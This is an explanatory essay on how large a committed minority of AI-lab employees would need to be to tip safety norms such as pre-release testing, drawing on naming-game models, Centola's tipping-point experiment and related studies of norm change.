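# How large a committed minority inside AI labs is needed to shift safety norms

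## What counts as a safety norm, and who would have to change

In artificial intelligence (AI), a safety norm is a shared expectation about how to handle risk. One example is the expectation that a company will test a new model (the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT) for dangerous abilities before releasing it. A few companies, the AI labs, build the most capable models. Some of their employees want stricter safety norms than their colleagues follow. Where those employees are a minority, it matters how many of them it would take to persuade the others.

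Sociologists, economists and physicists have asked the same question about other groups. They use the term "committed minority" for people who keep to a new practice whatever others do. The tipping point, or critical mass, is the share of committed people above which a population quickly abandons the old practice. Published tipping points range from under 1% to over 40%. The best-known figure, about 25%, comes from *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), in which Centola, Becker and colleagues planted activists in small online groups that had already agreed on a name for a picture.

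The 25% figure came from an experiment with pictures. In *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, the University of Pennsylvania's announcement of the result, Sloane applied it to "any kind of movement or initiative". Centola and colleagues were more careful, writing that they did not expect 25% to be a universal value and that only further work could show where their findings apply.

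### Conventions, social norms and written rules

On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. The government ordered the change, and it went smoothly, presumably because nobody wanted to keep left while expecting everyone else to keep right. In *Diagnosing Norms*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri uses the case to show what holds a practice in place. She asks what people would do if those around them behaved differently. Using an umbrella is only a custom, because someone caught in the rain would still put one up. Drivers would change sides if everyone else did, which makes driving on the right a convention, a practice people follow because others follow it.

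People follow a social norm because they believe that others follow it and that others think they ought to follow it too, often with disapproval for anyone who doesn't. Bicchieri calls the first belief an empirical expectation and the second a normative expectation. A convention can exist with only empirical expectations. Her example of a social norm is the cinema queue, where a person who pays to cut in at the front outrages everyone behind.

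AI work has both conventions and social norms. Labs release a "system card" with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. The name is a convention, and if the other labs switched to a different one, the last lab would probably follow without regret. If researchers at a lab expect one another to report a worrying test result before a launch, and think less of a colleague who keeps quiet, then reporting is a social norm there. A newcomer will pick it up whether or not any document mentions it.

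Unlike a social norm, a written company policy has an author, a date and a procedure for changing it. The main examples are frontier safety policies, such as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, in which companies publish rules for what they will do when their models reach dangerous abilities. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Bicchieri (2014) draws a similar line between laws and social norms in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*. Her example is employment, where contracts formally regulate the relation between employer and employee, but reputation and gossip usually have more influence.

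The same practice can rest on any of these supports. An engineer may test a model because she thinks tests catch real problems, because other teams plan their work around the results, because her colleagues would think badly of her otherwise, or because the company's policy demands it. These reasons look alike from outside, but changing the practice would take different pressure in each case. A group of colleagues can change what people on a team expect of each other, but to change the policy, they need the few people with the authority to rewrite it. The policy may also have legal backing. OpenAI wrote its framework partly to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

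### Five norms that could shift

Testing before release is the best-documented safety norm. In its framework, OpenAI commits to evaluating models before deployment and to holding a model back if the remaining risk is too high. Even this norm can shift. OpenAI exempts much of the risk that models will manipulate people from this testing, because it says monitoring after release may address that risk better.

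Publishing the results is a separate practice, since a company can test thoroughly without publishing what it finds. OpenAI has said it will keep publishing its risk assessment findings with each frontier model release. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, with sensitive passages removed from the public version. Until July 2026, all Anthropic staff with regular clearance were entitled to the full text. Now the company guarantees it to at least 200 employees, and the rest receive a version with minimal cuts.

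Another safety norm is speaking openly about catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of a deadly pandemic or worse. Written rules can do no more than protect people who speak up. Anthropic, for instance, commits not to bind current or former employees to contracts that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public, and it offers staff an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its policy. Whether a researcher speaks up in a meeting depends a good deal on how she thinks her colleagues will react.

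The remaining two norms cost a company more because they delay products. One is putting off a launch when the safety team advises it. The other is holding back a dangerous model, either whatever competitors do or only if they hold back too. Anthropic has taken both positions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections. Its current policy commits it to delay in two situations: when it has a clear lead, and when its competitors can show strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Anthropic adds that it may pause in other cases, but it does not commit to doing so.

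### A quarter of whom?

The theory of tipping points starts from each person's threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will act too. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) traces this idea to a 1978 model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter. Suppose five engineers are each deciding whether to ask for more testing time before a launch. The first will ask regardless, the second if one person has asked, the third if two have, and so on, so all five end up asking. If the second engineer's threshold were two instead of one, only the first would ask, even though the group's average threshold would barely change.

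Members of a committed minority have a threshold of zero, and they do not drop out when nobody joins them. Bicchieri's account suggests that some of them hold as a moral conviction a rule that their colleagues treat as a social norm, so other people's behaviour gives them no reason to abandon it. In *Tipping to Climate Action* (2025), a modelling paper, the old convention persists unless the minority exceeds a critical size, in which case the whole population adopts the minority's view.

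A committed minority's share depends on which group is counted. In the experiment by Centola and colleagues, each population was a closed online group whose members met in random pairs, with no boss among them. An AI lab has no such clear boundary. The relevant group there is what *Diagnosing Norms* calls a reference network, the people whose actions and approval matter to someone making a particular decision. They need not be the people nearby. In one of Bicchieri's examples, residents of Brazilian favelas punish theft within their own group but not theft outside it.

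Whether a committed minority has passed a 25% tipping point depends on whom their colleagues look to. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 employees of a 4,000-person lab are committed to a stricter testing practice, and 60 of them work in one department of 200. They make up 30% of that department, 2.5% of the lab, and 0.1% of a worldwide research field of 100,000. If the relevant population is the set of leading companies, they do not amount to even one member.

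Three populations matter most for safety norms. The widest is all AI researchers, in universities and institutes as well as companies. They share conferences, a vocabulary and a sense of which worries are respectable, and no one is in charge of them. Norms about speaking openly on catastrophic risk exist largely at this level. Changes in such norms spread from person to person, roughly as in the models.

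The second population is the staff of one lab. In Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution*, Centola said that businesses suit his result very well because employees spend most of the day coordinating with one another and want to show that they are good members of the firm. That is plausible for how a team runs its tests or how frankly people talk in meetings, but it fits launch decisions much less well, because a few people make them for everyone.

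The last population is the leading companies themselves. Early in 2025 a venture capitalist, writing in Brookings' *Researchers United?*, listed eight: OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, Databricks, xAI, and groups within Google, Microsoft and Meta. A quarter of these would be two, but a percentage means little in a population so small, where the members differ enormously in size and each has a commercial reason to watch the others. The populations also overlap. An engineer at one lab may care more about what former colleagues at a rival think of them than about what their own lab's sales staff think.

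### Who can change a practice inside a lab

Labs differ in detail, but a leading lab has research teams, which design and train models, and product teams, which turn the models into something customers can use. Safety teams test for dangerous abilities and build safeguards. Executives direct these teams and control the budgets, and a board oversees the executives.

Employees below the leadership can influence much of a lab's daily work. An investor writing for Brookings argues that even fairly new hires can affect how a lab tests a model, and that a small number of committed employees is enough to influence development. He bases this on impressions and conversations, not measurements, and he acknowledges that there may be no employee who can stop a risky release alone.

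The companies' own documents support his point about the limit. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from across the company recommends which safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees those decisions and, according to OpenAI (2025), can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the attorneys general of California and Delaware also secured a concession when OpenAI restructured that directors must consider only the company's mission on safety and security questions.

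At Anthropic, by contrast, specialists draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans for a model go ahead. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the company's directors, must also approve the report. To change the policy itself, the chief executive and the officer must propose the change, and the board must approve it in consultation with the trust. Staff can comment and report breaches but have no vote.

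A group far too small to tip a workforce might still change a launch if its members hold the right posts. But those posts change when a lab reorganizes. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. In August, OpenAI disputed a *Financial Times* report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team, one of its safety teams, in July, and said the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Anyone estimating what share of a lab's staff works on safety has to settle such disputes first.

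### Talk, conduct and rules

"Shifting a norm" can mean that people change what they say, that they change what they do, or that the company changes its rules. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. *Diagnosing Norms* notes that psychologists have repeatedly found that general attitudes predict behaviour poorly. A lab's staff could say in a survey that launches should wait for the safety team, and still go on launching on schedule. People can also change what they do without changing their opinions. Participants in the experiment by Centola and colleagues switched to the minority's name for a picture because matching their partners earned them money, and they didn't need to think the name was better.

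A written rule can change before people's behavior does, or after. Sweden's order to drive on the right worked at once because drivers wanted to match each other. When sixteenth-century French laws reserved velvet and gold lace for princes, Montaigne complained that the ban only made everyone else keener to wear them. AI offers a smaller example. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to test its models every three months (Anthropic, 2026). In a review of the first year, the company found that it had finished one round three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Its staff had taken the extra days to do the tests better. The next version lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

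## Why coordination produces a tipping point

In the models behind the published tipping points, people meet in pairs, with no written rules, and each does best by using the same practice as the other. Economists call this a coordination game, and names are the standard example. If everyone at a lab says "system card", an engineer who insists on "model report" will confuse her colleagues and will probably give up after a few days. A member of a committed minority would keep using "model report" despite the confusion.

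Because the committed minority keeps using its term, everyone else hears it more often. An employee who keeps meeting people who say "model report" may eventually find it easier to say it too, and then her colleagues hear it from her as well. Once the committed minority is large enough, converts make new converts faster than the majority can win them back. This happens at about 10% of the group in one well-known model and about 24% in another.

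### The naming game

Researchers first used the naming game to study how a group with nobody in charge comes to share a word. In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (2011), Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues used a version with two names to find out how large a committed minority must be to replace an old name, B, with a new one, A. Each person knows only A, only B, or both.

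At the start, the committed people know only the name A and everyone else knows only the name B. At every step, the computer picks a speaker at random and then a listener. The speaker says a name she knows, choosing at random if she knows both. If the listener already knows that name, both keep it and forget the other. If not, the listener adds it to the names she knows. Committed people speak and listen like anyone else, but they never learn B.

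An ordinary engineer in this population starts out knowing only the name B. The first time a committed colleague speaks to her, she also learns A. If the next person she talks to says A, she drops B. But while most people still use B, the next person will probably say B, and she will drop A. When the minority is small, engineers therefore keep learning A and then going back to B.

To find out when the minority gets ahead, Xie and colleagues assumed a very large population and wrote down how its make-up changes on average. Physicists call these mean-field equations. Let p be the committed share of the population, and let a, b and m be the shares of uncommitted people who know only A, only B, and both:

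rate of change of a = −ab + m² + ma + 1.5pm

rate of change of b = −ab + m² + mb − pb

Each term is the effect of one kind of meeting. In the first line, −ab is the rate at which people who know only A learn B from people who know only B, and so come to know both. When two people who know both names meet, they settle on the one the speaker picks, which adds m² to each line. The terms ma and mb are the net gains from meetings between people who know both names and people who know one. Without p, the two lines would be mirror images. Committed people make them differ by teaching A to people who know only B (−pb) and by bringing people who know both names over to A (1.5pm).

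With no committed people, the majority's name always prevails, as *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) notes. With 5% committed, the modeled population soon settles into a stable state in which about 89% know only the old name, between 5% and 6% know both, and fewer than 1% are full converts.

The equations also balance at a second point, where about 45% of people know only the old name. This balance is unstable, so if something pushed the population past it, the new name would take over. As the committed share grows, the two balance points move towards each other. They meet when that share reaches 9.79%, with 65% of people still knowing only the old name. With any more committed people, neither balance point exists and the old name dies out. This is why the change is sudden, and why a minority just short of the tipping point achieves so little.

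In a finite population, the new name always takes over eventually, because a long enough run of lucky meetings will give it enough users to spread on its own. The committed share determines how long this takes. Xie and colleagues found that below the tipping point, the time to consensus grows exponentially with the size of the population, so doubling the population roughly squares the time. Above the tipping point, the time grows only logarithmically, so doubling the population adds a fixed amount.

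In *Minority Rules* (2011), Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's announcement of the result, co-author Boleslaw Szymanski said that a committed minority below 10% would need a time comparable to the age of the universe to win over the majority. That is a fair description for a large population, but it would be misleading for a team of twenty. One committed person is 5% of that team, and a few lucky conversations might be enough to win over the majority.

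The announcement also said that the majority will always adopt a belief that 10% of people hold unshakably. The paper's claim is narrower, as Xie and colleagues recommended their model for cases where people lose little by changing their minds or do so without deliberating. They also noted that the American civil-rights movement rose shortly after African Americans passed 10% of the population. This is weak support, since belonging to a group is different from being committed to a cause.

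The existence of a tipping point does not depend on the exact rules. Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014), in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, let people who knew both names sometimes refuse to drop either, and still found a tipping point with the same exponential and logarithmic waiting times on either side of it. But in a population with no committed members, once people refused more than half of the time, neither name took over and most people went on knowing both. Something similar could happen at a lab where teams run an old safety test and a new one side by side and see no reason to choose.

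### Copying the commonest practice

A person in the naming game who knows two names picks one at random. Centola and colleagues thought people would choose more carefully, and in the supplement to their 2018 paper they gave each person a memory. Each person remembers the last M names they heard and, when speaking, says the most common one because it gives them the best chance of matching their partner. Economists call this a best response. Only listeners update their memories, adding the latest name and dropping the oldest.

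Centola and colleagues set the memory length, M, at 12, based on how people had played in an earlier experiment on the same website. A model with a memory of about that length predicted roughly 80% of players' choices. They then simulated 1,000 people, each with an average of 1,000 interactions. A committed minority of 24.1% failed to overturn the old name, but one of 24.2% succeeded.

A short calculation gives the same figure without simulation. It uses an equation that Wyse and Foxall (2024) published for this model in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*. C is the committed share, and q is the share of all plays (names spoken) that are new. G(q) is the chance that new plays make up most of an ordinary person's memory, with a six-six tie counting as half. It is calculated in the same way as the chance of getting mostly heads from twelve tosses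 of a weighted coin.

New plays come from committed people, who always make them, and from ordinary people whose memories have tipped. If the population is in a steady state, then

q = C + (1 − C)G(q)

Solving for C gives

C = (q − G(q)) / (1 − G(q))

C is the committed share that would hold the new practice steady at a given level. If 20% of plays are new, an ordinary person remembers 2.4 new plays on average, and the chance that new plays are a majority of those remembered, G, is only 1.17%. So C = (0.20 − 0.0117) / (1 − 0.0117), or about 0.191. When 32% of plays are new, G rises to 0.103 and C to 0.242. At 40%, G is 0.247, and C falls to 0.204.

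The tipping point is the highest value of C, about 24.2%, which occurs when q is near 32%. With 20% committed, the new practice climbs to about 21% of plays and stops, with ordinary people using it less than 2% of the time. With 24% committed, it stops just short of 30%, and ordinary people use it about 7% of the time. With 25% committed, it keeps spreading, because no level of q requires that many committed people to hold it steady. Once q passes 32%, converts increasingly sustain the practice themselves, and once half of all plays are new, they no longer need the minority.

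The tipping point is as precise as 24.2% only if the minority has plenty of time. In the simulations by Centola and colleagues, each person spoke about once per round, and even a committed group making up half the population had not converted everyone after 20 rounds. After 45 rounds, most minorities above the tipping point had succeeded, but those between 25% and 30% could still fall short. Nearly all of them succeeded after about 100 rounds.

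The length of a round would depend on the practice. If people at a lab encountered a testing habit once a week, 45 rounds would take about ten months. If it came up only at major launches, say every two months, 45 rounds would take more than seven years, and many of the original staff would have left by then.

### Why one model gives 10% and the other 24%

The two models differ in who can change, as well as in the decision rule, which the supplement gives as the only difference. Both speakers and listeners can change in the naming game of Xie and colleagues, whereas only listeners change in the best-response model. *Social Influencing and Associated Random Walk Models* (Zhang, Lim and colleagues, 2011) simulated a naming game in which only listeners change and estimated its tipping point at about 8%. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (Mistry, Zhang and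 colleagues, 2015) later derived the exact value, 7.2%.

The tipping point is higher when speakers change too, probably because saying the old name leads people who know both names to drop the new one. Almost every listener knows the old name, so when such a person says it, speaker and listener both settle on it. When she says the new name, most listeners are hearing it for the first time, so she keeps both. The decision rule therefore has to account for an even larger gap on a like-for-like comparison, from 7.2% to 24.2%.

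The same steady-state equation covers both models as long as only listeners change. For the naming game, Wyse and Foxall derived G = (q² + q) / (2(q² − q + 1)). Putting this into the equation gives C = q(1 − 2q) / (2 − q), which peaks at 7.2% when q is about 27%, in agreement with Mistry and colleagues. The table compares the two models using figures calculated from these equations.

| Share of all plays that are new | Naming game: ordinary people's plays that are new | Naming game: committed share that holds this level | Memory of 12: ordinary people's plays that are new | Memory of 12: committed share that holds this level |
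|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 0.03% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 14.3% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 19.1% |
| 25% | 19.2% | 7.1% | 3.4% | 22.3% |
| 32% | 27.0% | 6.9% | 10.3% | 24.2% |
| 40% | 36.8% | 5.0% | 24.7% | 20.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

When a fifth of plays use the new name, ordinary people in the naming game already use it about a seventh of the time, while people who remember their last twelve plays hardly use it at all. In the naming game, a person who hears the new name once starts using it half of the time, and one who hears it twice in a row switches to it entirely. A person who remembers twelve plays of the old name can hear the new one five times without changing what she does, and the sixth time only ties the two names in her memory.

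Two extreme cases show where the tipping point comes from. In the first, each person repeats the last name she heard, so she uses the new name as often as other people do. She never pulls the population back towards the old name, so any committed minority, however small, will eventually succeed. In the second, each person knows exactly how common each name is. She would keep using the old name until half of all plays used the new one, so the minority would have to be close to 50% of the population.

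Real people are somewhere in between. They judge what is normal from a limited number of encounters, and some happen to meet the minority several times in a short period. Those people switch, and others then hear the new practice from them. A minority well short of half can succeed this way, but only if these chance runs of encounters are common enough for one to help produce the next.

This suggests the tipping point should be lower for practices people pick up casually. Engineers might start using a new label for a test after hearing it twice. But they would probably want to see a new way of judging whether a model is safe to release used several times before adopting it. The best-response model is therefore the more plausible starting point for safety norms. Centola and colleagues later tested that model on human groups.

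### What both models take for granted

Everyone in these models has the same influence. Centola and colleagues describe the minority as having no more power or resources than anyone else, so its strength comes only from its commitment. A lab's head of research, by contrast, can address the whole staff at once. Even among people of equal rank, some talk far more than others, and Mistry and colleagues found that a minority made up of the most talkative people could be much smaller and still change the norm.

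Both models also pair people at random, whereas lab employees mostly meet their own team. If the committed people all work on safety, they will spend much of their time persuading one another. Moving them between teams might help. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, committed members change places with their neighbours in a network, and under many settings the whole population eventually adopts their practice.

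Nobody in either model has the authority to order a switch, block one, or punish a colleague for making it. This is a large omission for a company, because even slight pressure from the centre can be decisive. Zhang and colleagues added a weak central influence, meant to resemble mass media, to their naming game. It nudged people who knew both names towards one of them. When a large population started out evenly divided, the favoured name almost always took over. Management could have a similar effect on a divided staff without issuing any orders.

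The new practice also adds no burden, since "model report" works just as well as "system card" did once everyone says it. A longer round of safety tests, by contrast, keeps delaying products even after the whole staff has accepted it. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that emotional and psychological attachment to established behaviour can add further resistance.

A safety practice that is burdensome to follow may not be a coordination game. Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, found that committed minorities produce a tipping point in coordination games. In other types of game, whether they do depends on how people update their behaviour, how strongly success influences what they copy, and who is connected to whom. Coordination models are therefore a reasonable guide to a safety practice that employees want to follow as long as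 their colleagues do, but a poor guide to one that each employee would rather leave to others.

Finally, members of the minority never tire of the argument, drop it for a promotion, or leave for another company. They also face no equally stubborn opponents, although some employees of a lab may be as committed to releasing models quickly as others are to testing them. In the studies Wyse and Foxall review, two opposing committed minorities of equal size keep the population from reaching consensus. If one is larger, the population adopts its practice. The number of committed people needed would then depend on how many are committed to the other side.

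## What happened when experimenters planted a minority in human groups

In 2015, Centola and colleagues ran an experiment with people to test their best-response model, which predicted a tipping point of about 25%. They recruited 194 people online and randomly assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. Those sizes must include the planted players, or confederates, because 194 people split into ten groups average only about 19 each.

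Each group saw one picture of a face. In every round, the website paired the players at random, and both partners typed a name for the face at the same time. Each player won 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, although nobody's total could fall below zero. The players then saw what their partners had typed. They did not know whom they were playing with or how many people were in the group.

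Every group soon settled on a name, which the researchers defined as everyone using it, with at most two exceptions. *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (Centola and Baronchelli, 2015) had already provided good evidence that this stage worked, with consistent results in groups of 12 to 96 people.

Then the confederates all started typing a different name, and typed only that name until the game ended. The researchers picked a name that had been popular in earlier experiments, such as "Mary", so that it would be about as attractive as the old one. Ordinary players could not tell who the confederates were. In six groups, the confederates had typed nothing until then, while in the other four they had helped establish the original name to save time.

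The ten groups formed five pairs. Both groups in a pair were the same size, but one had a minority below 25% and the other had a minority of 25% or more. In the groups with smaller minorities, a few players tried the new name, but the groups kept the old one. By the final round, only about 6% of ordinary players, on average, were using the new name. In the groups with larger minorities, minorities of 25% to 27% persuaded between 72% and 100% of ordinary players to switch, and a minority of 31% persuaded all of them. In one pair, the minority that succeeded had just one more member than the one that failed.

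### What ten groups can establish

If the size of the minority made no difference and five of the ten groups were going to switch anyway, the chance that those five would be exactly the ones with the larger minorities would be 1 in 252, so size almost certainly mattered.

The exact tipping point is much less certain. The largest minority to fail was 21% and the smallest to succeed was 25%. In a group of 24, that is the difference between five confederates and six. A tipping point of 22% would fit the results as well as one of 24.9%.

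Chance widens the range further. When Centola and colleagues simulated groups of 24 over 45 rounds, about as long as the real games lasted, the tipping point could fall between 20% and 30%. Their experiment had only ten groups, too few to measure how often a minority of 23% or 27%, for example, would succeed. In the university's announcement, Sloane emphasized the single extra confederate, but a few lucky pairings could have made the same difference.

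The experiment is more convincing as a test between models. Every minority was at least 15% of its group, so if the tipping point were 10%, as in the naming game of Xie and colleagues, all ten should have won. Later papers have described the results imprecisely. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), a review, credits the experiment with confirming the predictions of a 2006 naming game, which is fair for the first stage, in which a group settles on a name, but not for the second. *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites it for a tipping point of around 20%, although no minority that small succeeded.

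The task also left out most of what makes a workplace norm hard to change. No player had a reason to prefer one name to another, and nobody had a reputation to protect. The human players earned the same 10 cents for matching on either name. Centola and colleagues describe unequal payments only in a computer simulation, although according to Sloane, the researchers doubled and tripled the payments for sticking with the old name and found that a minority could still overturn it.

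### A similar experiment with stubborn bots

*Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* (Ye, Zino and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar experiment with 148 people in 20 groups. Each group had 12 players, including two, three or four bots (17%, 25% or 33%). The players imagined they were on a company's board and chose between two products, Eta and Tao. After each round, they saw how the whole group had voted. At first, all but one of the bots backed whichever product was ahead. Once all the humans had agreed on it, every bot switched to the other product and kept voting for it.

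In 16 of the 20 groups, the humans followed the bots, but the rules made this more likely. The players shared a bonus only if the vote was unanimous, and the bonus started at £12 and shrank by 25p a round. Since the bots would never switch, the humans could collect it only by joining them. The humans also had little attachment to their first choice, which most groups had agreed on within three rounds.

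Even so, a 25% minority did not always succeed. Among the groups with three bots, at least one switched quickly, one held out for several rounds and then switched, and one never switched. Ye and colleagues think the players were part of the reason for the difference. They classed 85 of their players as "explorers", who would try an option while it was still unpopular, and 53 as non-explorers, who mostly waited until it was clearly winning.

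They then built these two types into a model of 1,000 people. A committed minority above 25% always won fairly soon, and one below 19% never won within 50,000 rounds. Between 19% and 25%, the result depended on the number of explorers. If this carries over to AI labs, the same number of committed people might succeed in a research team that likes trying new methods and fail in a more cautious one.

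### When the first people to change lose money

In both of these experiments, the new practice was no better than the old one. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) studied groups whose practice had become bad for them. The experimenters divided 1,020 students at the University of California, San Diego, into 54 laboratory groups, most with 20 members.

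In each period, the students met in random pairs and chose either blue or green. At first everyone earned more for choosing blue, so blue became the norm. Then, at random times, individual students began to earn more for green, until almost the whole group would have gained by switching. All of them knew this was happening. But partners who chose different colours each paid a penalty, and the rarer a student's colour was in the group, the more she paid, so the first students to choose green lost the most.

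The researchers planted no confederates, so any minority had to form from students who were willing to take those losses. To work out when others would join them, let b be what a student gains by choosing green instead of blue, p the largest possible penalty, and x the share of the group choosing green. Suppose the penalty is proportional to the share choosing the other colour. A student who chooses green meets a blue partner with probability 1 − x and then pays p(1 − x), so she expects to lose p(1 − x)². If she chooses blue, she expects to lose px². The difference between the two is p(1 − 2x), and green pays better once b is larger than that, which happens when

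x > 0.5 − 0.5(b/p)

Andreoni and colleagues call the right-hand side the tipping threshold. Unlike the tipping point in the naming experiment, it counts everyone who is choosing green, for whatever reason. At the threshold, even a student who doubts she can influence anybody would do better by joining them. The threshold is 43% if the benefit is 14% of the maximum penalty, and 30% if the benefit is 40% of it.

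The researchers tried eight variations, each with six groups. With a threshold of 43%, none of the six groups changed. *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a VoxEU summary by the same researchers, reports that almost everyone in these groups came to prefer green, but the share choosing it never rose above 20%.

| What the researchers changed | Tipping threshold | Groups that switched to green |
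|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty for a mismatch | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| A poll of which colour students preferred | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about what most people preferred | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Groups of half the size | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| A reward for the four students who chose the winning colour longest | 43% | 3 of 6 |
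| Instant information about what others chose | 43% | 1 of 6 |

Andreoni and colleagues had predicted that groups would change if the threshold was below about 35%, because enough students would be willing to go first. The prediction was right for 23 of the 24 groups in the first four rows. They also applied their model to the ten groups in the naming experiment and predicted every result correctly.

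The students who went first tended to be more comfortable with risk and to dislike conformity more. Going first left most of them worse off, even in groups that switched, where the large majority would have earned more if everyone had kept choosing blue throughout. Rewarding early movers produced more of them in every group, but half of the groups still failed to change. The researchers' explanation is that early movers needed slightly more cautious students to follow them, and the reward did nothing for those students.

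When the students could set the penalties, the penalties rose over time, even though low ones would have made change easy. According to VoxEU, students who still preferred blue set high penalties first, and students who preferred green then did the same to avoid the cost of a messy transition. Students who had just lost a lot of money were especially likely to raise the penalty for others.

The poll and the public information worked well, even though they didn't change the payments. They changed how much support for green the students expected. Instant information about choices had nearly the opposite effect. Students could see at once that hardly anyone had joined the early movers, and fewer of them tried green.

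A better practice can spread from a small start when early adopters face no penalty. In *Indirect social influence and diffusion of innovations*, Miranda, Pereda and colleagues (2024) placed 592 people, over 21 sessions, in networks of 31 copied from friendships among doctors. Four people in each network (13%) started with a new colour and the rest with an old one. The group earned money if everyone agreed on a colour, and more if it was the new one. By the third round, 85% to 89% of people had tried the new colour. That figure includes anyone who had chosen it even once, so some may have switched back, and between five and seven of the 21 sessions never reached full agreement. The larger reward probably did more to spread the colour than the four starters did. The starters were also free to change their minds, so 13% is not an estimate of how large a committed minority must be.

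### When the new practice belongs to the other side

Ehret, Constantino and colleagues (2022), in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, studied what happens when a new practice reminds people of a group they dislike. They ran their experiment online around the 2020 American presidential election and analysed the choices of 805 people in 68 groups. Each group started with 12 members, all Democrats or all Republicans. In every period, each player pressed one of two buttons and earned 200 points for matching a random partner or 50 points for not matching.

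Once most of a group was pressing the same button, the researchers chose half of its members at random and offered them 350 points for pressing the other button, whatever their partners did. The other half could still earn 200 points only by matching their partners.

In some groups, the buttons carried the neutral symbols @ and #. By the end, about 94% of the players with a bonus and 76% of those without one were pressing the new button. Ehret and colleagues calculate a spillover to measure how far a change spreads beyond the people with a direct incentive. If φ is the share of the group with a bonus and q is the final share choosing the new option, the spillover is (q − φ) / (1 − φ) whenever q is larger than φ. It averaged 0.69 in these groups, meaning that the increase beyond φ was on average about 69% of the largest increase possible.

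In the other groups, one button showed a triumphant Donald Trump and the other a triumphant Joe Biden. The pictures had no effect on anyone's pay. Every group settled quickly on its own party's candidate, and only about 66% of the players who could earn the bonus then switched, along with 22% of the others. The average spillover was slightly below zero. About a third of the players with a bonus refused to press the rival's picture, giving up at least 150 points, worth $1.50 if that period counted towards their pay. The more hostile people felt towards the other party, the less likely they were to switch.

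The bonus went to half of each group, a larger share than any of the models require for a committed minority. But the people who received it were not committed to the new button, and they promoted it only by pressing it, so the experiment did not show how a determined minority would have fared. It suggests that the number of people who switch early matters less once a practice is identified with the other side. If a lab's staff came to associate stricter testing with a rival company or a political camp, a few more supporters might change very little. Ehret and colleagues suggest weakening the link between a practice and an identity before promoting the practice, but they did not test this.

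Wu and colleagues asked 456 students at a Chinese university for their real opinions on three contested questions, such as who bears the main responsibility for the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The students answered on a scale from 1 to 99 and were divided into 16 networks of about 28 people. In each network, the researchers treated the seven people with the most distinct minority view (about 25%) as the minority, but did not ask anyone to hold firm. Over three rounds of seeing other people's answers, both sides moved towards each other, but the minority generally moved further.

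In half of the networks, the researchers arranged for minority members to see more answers from people who agreed with them. Those minorities moved less toward the majority's view and drew the majority closer to their own. Committed people in the models never waver, so they gain nothing from meeting one another. Safety staff at a lab presumably waver sometimes, so they may need some contact with each other as well as with everyone else. Too much contact with each other could reduce their influence. When the researchers showed everyone in a network mostly like-minded answers, the minority held together better but influenced the majority less.

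### Which experiment most resembles a safety norm

The naming experiment is a reasonable guide to norms such as what a lab's staff call a test or how they lay out a report. For a norm such as asking for more testing time before a launch, the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues is a closer match. An engineer may look obstructive if she is the first to ask, but less so if nine others already have. Her colleagues decide how unpleasant to make asking for her, much as the students set one another's penalties. And a team can keep rushing its launches after most of its members have privately come to dislike doing so.

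The experiment matches a lab imperfectly. Once a group had switched to green, its members lost nothing by choosing it, whereas longer testing causes delays. The researchers also made sure that all the students would end up preferring green, and told the students this. A lab's employees may disagree about whether more testing is worth the delay.

Blue and green were also equally easy to choose, but following a safety rule usually takes more work than breaking it. In the experiment behind *Contagion and escalation of rule violations*, people who saw others break a rule became much more likely to break it themselves, while seeing others follow it had little effect. If lab staff react the same way, a few colleagues who skip a test could weaken a testing norm more than the same number of careful colleagues could strengthen it.

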